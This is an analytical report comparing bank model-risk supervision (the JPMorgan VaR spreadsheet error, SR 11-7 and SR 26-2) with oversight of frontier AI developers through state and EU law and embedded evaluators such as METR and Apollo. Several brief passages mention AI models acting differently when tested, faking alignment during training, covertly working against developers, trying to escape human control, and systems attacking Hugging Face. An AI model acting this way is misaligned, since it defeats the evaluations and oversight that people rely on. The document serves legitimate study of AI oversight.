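An analyst in the CIO built the new model because the CIO thought the old one overstated its risk. According to the Task Force, the analyst had never built a value-at-risk model before and did not get the support he asked for. Staff ran the calculation through a series of Excel spreadsheets, copying and pasting data by hand from one to the next.

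JPMorgan had a Model Review Group to catch problems like these. The group noticed the manual process and called it error-prone. It accepted limited back-testing because the CIO lacked the data for more. It also chose not to compare the new model's results with the old one's, reasoning that the new model was more sophisticated and so would be more accurate. The Task Force found some evidence that the group had hurried under pressure and may therefore have been more willing to overlook the operational flaws. The group approved the model at the end of January, and the CIO's reported value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million.

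One of the errors that the bank later found was in a formula for how much a rate had changed. The analyst had meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

intended: (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

actual: (new − old) / (new + old)

If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the intended formula gave a change of 9.5 percent, but the spreadsheet gave 4.8 percent. The Task Force concluded that this error probably halved the estimated volatility. It could not tell how much the error lowered value at risk, partly because it was unclear whether every instrument was affected. The fall in value at risk from $132 million to $66 million cannot all be attributed to the error, since the CIO had expected a lower figure from the new method anyway.

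In April 2012 the bank reported that the CIO's value at risk had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. In May it went back to its old model and restated the average as $129 million. By the end of the year it had lost at least $6.2 billion on the portfolio.

The spreadsheet was only one cause of the loss. Traders built the positions, and the subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. Those breaches were warnings, but the bank's new model removed one of the most visible ones while the traders were still adding to their positions.

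### Which check should have caught it

Outcomes analysis had the best chance of catching the error. Losses should exceed a correct estimate of this kind on about 13 of 250 trading days. If the estimate is half what it should be, and gains and losses follow a bell curve, losses will exceed it on about 51 days. A proper back-test over the previous year would almost certainly have revealed a difference that large. The CIO's lack of data was therefore a reason to withhold approval, or at least to keep the old bank model running alongside the new one.

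Waiting for live results would have been less reliable, because outcomes analysis needs results that the people under review do not control. The subcommittee found that CIO traders had valued their positions in ways that hid losses, so the CIO's own daily figures would have made both its results and the estimates look better than they were.

Comparing the two bank models would have taken even less work. The reviewers would have seen the figure halve for the same portfolio and could have asked the CIO to account for the difference line by line. Recalculating a few rates by hand might also have exposed the faulty formula. But the Task Force found that staff often changed formulas and code, so a single check in January might have missed an error introduced later, which monitoring is meant to catch.

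Early in 2012, another of the bank's measures, of possible losses over a year, indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion. That turned out to be close to the actual loss, but a CIO risk manager had dismissed the result as "garbage".

The Model Review Group was separate from the CIO and spotted the manual process, but it seems to have lacked the standing, or the will, to make an impatient business wait. The subcommittee also criticised the OCC, whose examiners did not follow up on the limit breaches or the model change, though they had heard about both from the bank. An examiner could have asked, without understanding credit derivatives, why a business that had just exceeded its limit was changing how it measured its risk.

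### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The agencies kept most of the procedure in 2026 but narrowed its reach and weakened its force.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a bank model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates | Only a "complex" method of this kind, excluding simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it |
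| Size of bank | No general threshold, though the FDIC mostly left out banks with under $1 billion in assets | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets, and smaller ones with unusually high model risk |
| Frequency of validation | A review of each bank model at least once a year, to see whether it worked and whether past validation was still sufficient | No fixed interval: the timing depends on purpose, method, changes, data and practical constraints |
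| Consequence of not following it | Formally guidance, but examiners often treated it as binding | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance, though breaches of law and unsafe practices can still bring action |

The old rule, SR 11-7, asked banks to review each year whether their models needed more validation, which could be much less work than validating everything again. People misread this as requiring annual validation often enough that in 2025 the OCC told community banks that its guidance did not require it. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin announcing the change to the old rule, mentions this clarification.

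Under the new definition, a spreadsheet that does only simple arithmetic is not a bank model. JPMorgan's spreadsheets would still have counted, because together they formed a complex statistical method. But the mistake was in simple arithmetic, and a bank could make the same mistake in a spreadsheet that nobody has to list or validate.

SR 26-2 also lets a bank use a model before validation is complete in some cases, such as when there is an urgent business need. The bank should then tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The exception is reasonable for a bank that quickly needs a new fraud filter, but a business that wanted a lower risk number in a hurry would also claim an urgent need. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had such a need in January 2012, because it was over its risk limit.

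The last row of the table matters most to an examiner. If a bank has never had an important model independently reviewed, the examiner can no longer criticise the bank just for departing from the guidance. The examiner has to show that the omission broke a law or was an unsafe or unsound practice, which is easier to do after a loss than before one.

### The agencies' reasons and the critics' reply

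The agencies said they were drawing on fifteen years of experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, and wanted banks to match their effort to the risk. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), a speech to a government roundtable, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said more bluntly that supervisors had expanded the old guidance beyond its original purpose and applied it in unintended ways. The law firm Davis Polk likewise wrote that examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law, and that many people found it both too prescriptive and unclear on important points.

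These complaints are compatible with the JPMorgan case, because an examiner can take up a lot of a bank's time with paperwork for a minor formula and still miss a formula that halves a reported risk. Ranking models by materiality is supposed to prevent this, and the agencies put more weight on it in 2026.

The critics mainly object that the agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies did so in a footnote, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old guidance was a poor fit for large language models but objects that the agencies removed it without putting anything in its place for these models. It also argues that calling a document guidance does little to settle whether it is legally a rule.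 GAO had concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, a law that lets Congress overturn agency rules. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test their AI systems and who challenges the results, and that banks will have to answer without knowing what a good answer is.

A second opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), is less critical of the agencies. It calls validation before use "nearly impossible" for systems that vendors keep updating and that staff use in ways nobody planned. It adds that not using a tool can also harm a bank, for instance if attackers have AI that finds software flaws while the bank's own is still being validated. This is a good argument against applying the old procedure unchanged, but not against having a procedure, and the article tells banks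 to build their own.

### Filling the gap for generative AI

Despite the exclusion, examiners had begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations by June 2026, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were asking banks about advanced models. Its sources said the questions included whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

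State regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of US banks, put their questions in writing sooner than the federal agencies. In *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape (2026) reported in September that the regulators' umbrella group had published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the agency's new name for AI, after an executive order. The framework applies mostly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Its sixteen components include permitted uses, human control, testing, vendors and independent challenge. The OCC (2026) disclosed that it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human reviewed and approved it.

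The framework ranks systems differently from SR 26-2. The OCC suggests judging an AI system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank gives it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. The agent would probably not count as a model under SR 26-2, because it doesn't estimate anything.

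The language of the OCC's framework is very permissive. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that the framework sets no enforceable standards and no new expectations for banks. In it, the OCC tells examiners that some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" and that banks may adapt how often and how independently they check a system. So examiners at national banks now have a list of things to ask about, but little to hold a bank to if they dislike the answers. The framework also doesn't bind the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

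Some of the gap concerns systems that banks buy from others. The agencies have proposed guidance on risks from outside suppliers, and in November they gave the public more time to comment (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). SR 26-2 already advises banks to validate the bank models they buy, even when the vendor keeps the code secret.

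### From bank models to AI models

If the bank guidance is applied to AI developers, the counterpart of a bank's model is the developer's evaluation method, not the AI model. That method consists of the tests, the elicitation, the thresholds and the reasoning that leads from a score to a conclusion such as "low risk". A bank model estimates a risk that lies elsewhere, in a loan or a portfolio. An error in a formula for predicting credit-card defaults doesn't change how likely borrowers are to pay. A frontier AI model is itself the source of the risk, so it corresponds to the portfolio.

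Much of the procedure carries over to AI developers. A developer can keep an inventory of its evaluations and mark the ones that a release decision depends on. Reviewers can ask whether an evaluation is conceptually sound, for instance why a score on 200 biology questions should reveal whether a novice could make a pathogen. They can look for shared weaknesses, such as every test using the same elicitation method. They can also ask who has the standing to get a conclusion changed. The biologist in the invented case at the start had expertise and perhaps independence, but lacked that standing.

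The JPMorgan case also suggests that examiners should watch for a developer switching to a new test that gives a lower score when its model is close to a threshold. The new test may well be better, because AI tests go out of date quickly, but an examiner should still ask for the results of both tests on the same AI model and an explanation of the difference.

Outcomes analysis is the hardest part to transfer to AI. A bank can compare a value-at-risk estimate with a new result every trading day, and a year of results can expose a bad estimate. A developer that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand may be wrong by a factor of fifty without any event revealing the error. Developers can check smaller predictions, but those checks do not directly test the estimate that matters most. An AI model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. A loan portfolio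 can't do that, although the people around a portfolio can distort the figures, as the CIO's traders did.

Michael Hsu, who led the OCC as acting comptroller until February 2025, argued in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that standard validation cannot be applied to generative AI. His reason was that generative AI can produce outputs far beyond what anyone programmed it to do and can take actions as well as answer questions. He wrote that AI evaluations resemble validation only as golf resembles baseball. He wants banks and supervisors to focus on outcomes instead of treating good processes as a substitute for them.

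Hsu's objection is strongest for the uses he has in mind. A bank can count how often its customer-service system gives a wrong answer, and an examiner who has that count shouldn't settle for a description of the bank's procedures. The objection is weaker for rare catastrophes, because no such count exists. It also has less force against reviewing how a developer judges its AI model, because Hsu is arguing about validating the model itself. A competent outsider can criticise an evaluation method's assumptions, data and error rates, even if this takes different skills from those of a bank's model reviewers.

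The two industries also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. SR 26-2 defines model risk by its financial consequences, and a bank bears many of those itself. JPMorgan had its own money at stake and a separate review group, and it still let a convenient estimate through. If an AI developer underestimated the risk of a pathogen or a cyberattack, most of the harm would fall on other people, so the developer has less reason to listen to a reviewer who wants to delay a release. The exception for urgent business needs is also a poor one to copy, because a bank can limit its use of an unvalidated formula and later switch it off, but a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot take them back.

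## Getting access: legal powers and who examines

US law lets OCC examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs without its permission and question its officers under oath. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but neither gives officials a comparable right to go through a developer's records. The European Union gives officials more access than either state does.

What officials may see and what they may judge are separate questions. A law can require a developer to have a process for assessing risk, to publish it, to follow it, or to make it good enough. Suppose a developer's published framework calls for three days of testing, and its staff test each new model for exactly three days. The developer meets the first three requirements. Only a regulator with authority over the quality of the process can object that three days is too short.

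### California's SB 53

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The act, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how they approach ten matters, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, and risks from models that only their own staff use.

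The law sets no minimum for any of the ten. The developer sets its own thresholds, decides how long to test, and reviews whether its own safeguards are adequate. If it departs from its own framework, it breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. A specific promise therefore creates more legal risk than a vague one, which gives developers a reason to write vaguely.

Officials would also have trouble noticing a departure. When a large developer releases a model, it publishes summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The developer writes all these documents, and the reporting rules don't entitle the office to see the tests behind a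 summary or interview the people who ran them.

A few provisions partly make up for this. The law protects employees who report dangers, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer may black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes, but it must keep the full version for five years, so a later investigation could examine it.

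In the invented case at the start, someone raised the threshold for "low risk" a month before the tests. If that counted as a material change to the framework, the developer would have to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Outsiders could then criticise the change, though perhaps only after the release. They would not learn that the biologist had objected unless the biologist came forward.

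### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 was stricter about access. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it would have let the state's attorney general read a developer's safety protocol without redactions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports Governor Kathy Hochul's objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She negotiated amendments that bring it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster describes the two states' required frameworks and release reports as identical.

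The main difference is who receives the information. The act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises New York's banks. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), large developers will send the office summaries of their internal-use assessments every three months and report incidents within 72 hours. They will also file a statement, renewed every two years, that identifies the company and, if it is privately held, every owner of 5 percent or more.

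Wiley's account mentions no power to inspect a developer or question its staff. But the office can issue regulations, including further reporting and publication requirements, which could partly make up for this. It might, for example, require developers to report how long testers had access to a model and whether they tried a version without its trained-in refusals. It is much less clear that the office could use the same power to declare a framework inadequate, because requiring a developer to report more doesn't oblige it to improve its practices.

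If the office is part of a bank supervisor, it will have colleagues who know how to read a firm's risk files and write up a deficiency. They are unlikely to know much about eliciting dangerous abilities from an AI model, so the office will still have to hire people who do.

### The EU AI Act and its code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A developer whose risk assessment is poor can therefore be in breach even if it has fully followed its own framework. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the two state laws.

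The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet this duty. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories write a framework and give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. Before putting a model on the European market, they also give the office a report explaining how they assessed the model's risks and why they consider them acceptable. At least once a year, they review whether the framework is still adequate and whether they have followed it. The public is entitled only to summaries, and only where publishing them helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

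Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the Commission can demand further documents from a developer. If those are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can itself evaluate the model, ask for access to source code and appoint independent experts to help. The Commission can then require safeguards or have a model withdrawn from the market. These powers apply only from 2 August 2026, which leaves little time to build up a record of their use. They also don't place anyone inside a company, so officials have to know what to ask for. The duties apply to models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally, whereas both state laws expressly cover internal use.

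| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a process exist? | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| Must the developer publish it? | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Only a summary, where needed |
| Can officials act if the developer doesn't follow it? | Yes, through the attorney general | Yes, through the attorney general | Yes, if the lapse breaches the Act |
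| Can officials judge whether it is good enough? | No standard in the law | No standard in the law, though the new office can write rules | Yes |
| What can officials see beyond published documents? | Summaries of internal-use assessments and incident reports | The same, plus ownership details and whatever the rules add | Full frameworks and model reports, other documents on demand, and the model |

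### Proposals in Congress

Three major proposals on frontier AI are before Congress, and none has become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The three proposals differ in how much they rely on process review. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so it is the closest to a model-by-model check. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator could stop a dangerous model but would have no federal standard for faulting how a developer assesses risk. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government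 evaluators inside the companies. It is the closest to bank supervision, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

### Examiners the developer pays

Legislators who want developers examined have to decide who will do it. The main candidates are public officials, auditors whom the developer hires, and outside assessors whom it lets in but does not pay.

The audit of company accounts is the familiar model for a paid audit. Its best-known failure involved the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more in 2000 from selling Enron other services than from auditing it. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect auditors.

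*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a stronger remedy. Factories there had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the factories in their sample, the researchers worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them a fixed fee from a central pool and have other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within a pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

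The researchers changed several things at once, so who paid may not explain the whole result. The repeat measurements matter particularly for AI. A second team can measure the same chimney, but two competent assessors may honestly disagree about whether a model's test results show that it is safe. Random assignment would also be hard to arrange at first, since so few organisations can do the work that METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI.

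### METR at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments before it had anyone inside the company. For a 2025 review, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies then approved what METR could disclose.

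In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access, citing the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement on 15 October. Six METR staff work in the company's offices on its equipment and can use its internal tools and systems almost as its own risk-assessment team can. METR will publish its results. Anthropic can require some redactions but, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), can't veto the results.

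This is a real change from the earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an agreement made before the announcement. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have blocked publication. It redacted nothing, however, and they changed none of their conclusions.

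Two reviews from 5 November show what an examiner with more access can find. Both concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research, which matters because a developer that uses its models to improve the next ones could advance their abilities faster than its safety work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but also thought that the models had plausibly crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds.

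That threshold involved a doubling of the pace of progress, and the public report's wording made the matter look more settled than it was. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, an article for a consultancy, compared what the public and METR could each read. Anthropic's public report described a large speed-up that still fell short of a doubling. Its private report put the central estimate just below a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

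An official who had only the public report could not have noticed this. A ban on false statements might not have covered it either, because the public statement may well have been true. The problem came to light only because someone could read the private estimate and say that the summary was poor.

The public has to take much of METR's own judgement on trust, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it was unable to discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

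### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" there too. The agreements that followed on 16 November, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. They cover METR and three other organisations, each assessing its own subject.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, will check four claims, including that training did not encourage such behaviour and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will set its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, the closest of the four assignments to a process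 review. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work, though he welcomed the programme and all four choices.

The terms for Apollo come from Mowshowitz's quotations and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The terms for Transluce are in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

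| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, meant to be ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like use of internal tools and systems | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
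| Publication | No company veto | Two public reports | A public report, with no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some, and METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can request it for confidential matter, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public matter, and Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions |

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee has some authority over the company and will also receive the unredacted report.

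The rules on talking to staff are the most restrictive. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. She said outsiders discover their blind spots through interviews.

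An assessor working under these rules would have struggled to find the overruled biologist in the invented case. The biologist would probably not be on the list, and the objection might exist only in a chat message. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Limited access is reasonable at the start of a pilot, but however long the pilot runs, employees are likely to say less if they know the company will hear of a conversation in advance.

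### What the bank comparison leaves out

Unlike a bank, an AI developer can dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, criticised Amodei's comparison mainly on this ground, arguing that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced its terms. The company's promise not to veto reports answers part of the criticism, but no law prevents it from ending the arrangement, and METR can't order a developer to correct anything. If a developer broke off an assessment just before a damaging report, that would attract attention, which offers some protection as long as the assessor is free to say what happened.

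Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds, from the assessors' perspective, that an assessment may achieve little if its findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Nothing in the table above requires either developer to delay a release because an assessor objects.

The case for placing evaluators inside AI companies is still strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company controls that a model test can't assess, such as whether monitoring covers every place where a model runs.

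Examiners with full access still need a standard for judging whether an assessment is good enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that one exists. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and that developers don't make the kind of standardised claims an auditor could verify. She thinks talk of auditing is premature, and that more of the evidence should be public so that researchers can work out the standards. Her argument is a stronger objection to the redactions in METR's November report than to METR's presence. It also suggests that, for now, an examiner can more confidently say that an assessment omitted something obvious than certify that it was adequate.

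### Expertise, pay and capture

A developer's staff know its systems better than any outside examiner. Anthropic wants its evaluators to understand how a test can go wrong, such as when a model pretends during training to share its developer's aims. Few people have that knowledge, and developers pay them very well. This was one of Wills's worries about public supervisors. Bank regulation offers a partial remedy. The US federal bank agencies set their own pay outside the general civil-service scale, and the OCC covers its costs with fees from the banks it supervises. An AI regulator could do the same, though it would compete with salaries far above those of most bank risk managers.

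The nonprofit METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which makes it less dependent on any one company than an auditor funded by fees. Transluce, also a nonprofit, takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. But METR still relies on AI companies for access to their models and free use of them. An assessor that mainly studies unreleased models has a lot to lose if a developer stops inviting it.

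Social ties are harder to regulate than fees. Gyges quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also have desks. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to an audited company would have to withdraw. The comparison is fair up to a point, but such strict rules would exclude many of the people who can currently do the job.

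Supervisors can gradually come to sympathise with the firms they watch, even when their legal position is secure. They call this "capture". In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, what had gone wrong with its supervision before the financial crisis. Its examiners worked inside the largest banks and had all the legal access they needed. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* found that they had been too deferential to the banks and that staff were afraid to contradict their superiors. One leader of a team based inside a bank told him that capture was visible within three weeks. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up and rewarding them for it.

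That advice proved hard to follow. In 2012 the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs who had concluded that the bank lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. Part of the dispute was whether the bank's existing documents amounted to a policy. Segarra sued, claiming she was fired for refusing to change her finding. The New York Fed denied it, and a court dismissed the case on legal grounds without deciding who was right.

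Beim's evidence came from interviews at a single institution after a disaster, when people were looking for explanations, so it can't show how common capture is. It does show that those examiners did not lack access. When it compared the METR team to resident bank examiners, Anthropic probably didn't intend so close a resemblance, but the team also sits among the people it assesses and depends on them for explanations.

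Bank regulators have several defences that AI assessors could copy. They rotate examiners between banks and have teams compare the same practice across several firms, which makes an unusual explanation easier to spot. US law also bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave, from taking paid work at a bank they supervised. OpenAI's terms for its assessors include disclosure of conflicts and a cooling-off period. But there are so few frontier developers that rotation would soon return assessors to the one they started with, and a long ban on joining a developer would put off many good candidates.

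### Keeping shared information safe

An examiner's files would be worth stealing because they might contain unreleased test results, descriptions of weak safeguards, or training methods that a competitor would want. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

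METR already limited what its own staff could see by giving each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and letting only the researchers on an evaluation read what the model produced (METR, 2026). Working on the developer's premises and equipment protects information further, because the most sensitive material never has to leave. But the developer then controls the assessors' machines and could in principle observe what they look at.

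The information officials collect needs legal protection as well as technical security. California exempts developers' incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law, and both states restrict who inside the government may read the confidential summaries. AI legislation could also borrow a rule from banking law, under which a bank that shows a privileged legal document to its federal supervisor can still withhold it from other people. Without a similar rule, a developer's lawyers have good reason to keep examiners from seeing the frankest internal discussions of risk, which are often the most useful documents.

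## Examining a developer's risk assessment step by step

An examiner deciding what to look for in an AI developer's files could start from the six questions US bank examiners ask about how a bank analyses country risk. Most of these questions need only modest changes to fit an AI developer.

| | Subject of the bank question | Question for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coverage of countries | Does the developer assess every serious threat from each model it is training, using or planning to release, with both test results and expert judgement? |
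| 2 | Timing | Does it carry out a formal assessment before each step that gives a model more access or more users, and follow changes in between? |
| 3 | Kinds of risk | Does it cover misuse by customers, harmful behaviour by the model itself and theft of the model, including risks peculiar to the tools and customers it has in mind? |
| 4 | Records and conclusions | Could someone else repeat the tests from the records, and do the people who decide on release learn how close the model is to each threshold? |
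| 5 | Resources | Did the evaluators have enough time, computing power, tools and skill to bring out what the model can do? |
| 6 | Comparison with other sources | Are the conclusions reasonable in light of outside evaluations, results for similar models and actual incidents? |

The question about timing changes most when applied to AI developers. A country's economy changes whether or not a bank lends there, so an annual analysis with updates makes sense. But a model can do more harm once its developer connects it to more systems or gives it to more people, so the assessment should come before each of those steps.

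OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages, which are research, use by staff and release to the public. According to a summary on a Japanese news site, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company has to review both the model and its safeguards before the model enters the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment. When staff start using it for their work, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which OpenAI treats as a major change in risk. An examiner can ask for the review done before each move and check which new risks it covered. For instance, the review before staff use should cover leaks of confidential data, and the review before release should cover users who want to do harm.

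### What the published frameworks reveal

An examiner can read the developer's safety framework before asking for anything confidential. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework received a score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, and a statement that the company "may" do something earned less than a commitment that it will. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. OpenAI scored 33 percent.

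| Part of the framework | Median | Best developer | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The last column shows what a developer would score if it copied the best of the twelve's provisions on each criterion. The gap between the median and this score is widest for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers could borrow good governance practices from other industries but mostly haven't, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. That seems right, so an examiner can fairly be stricter about a missing audit function than about an imprecise estimate of catastrophic risk.

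The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, which the graders call aspirational. The scores also cover only what companies had written down, so a careful developer with a thin document scores badly. A company with a good document may not follow it. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without the model card (a public summary of a model's tests and limits) that its framework had promised. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a process was present, not how good it was, so a company could earn a high mark for defining thresholds even if it set them too high to catch anything.

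Rankings depend heavily on what the graders count. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent in this study, but another project that also counted research and model cards gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. The graders disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third. The results are also partly out of date, because they cover a May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026.

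An examiner should therefore use the scores to decide where to look first, because a framework can contain every expected heading and still be inadequate. For example, METR (2025) published a template that any developer can fill in, based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, but warned that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

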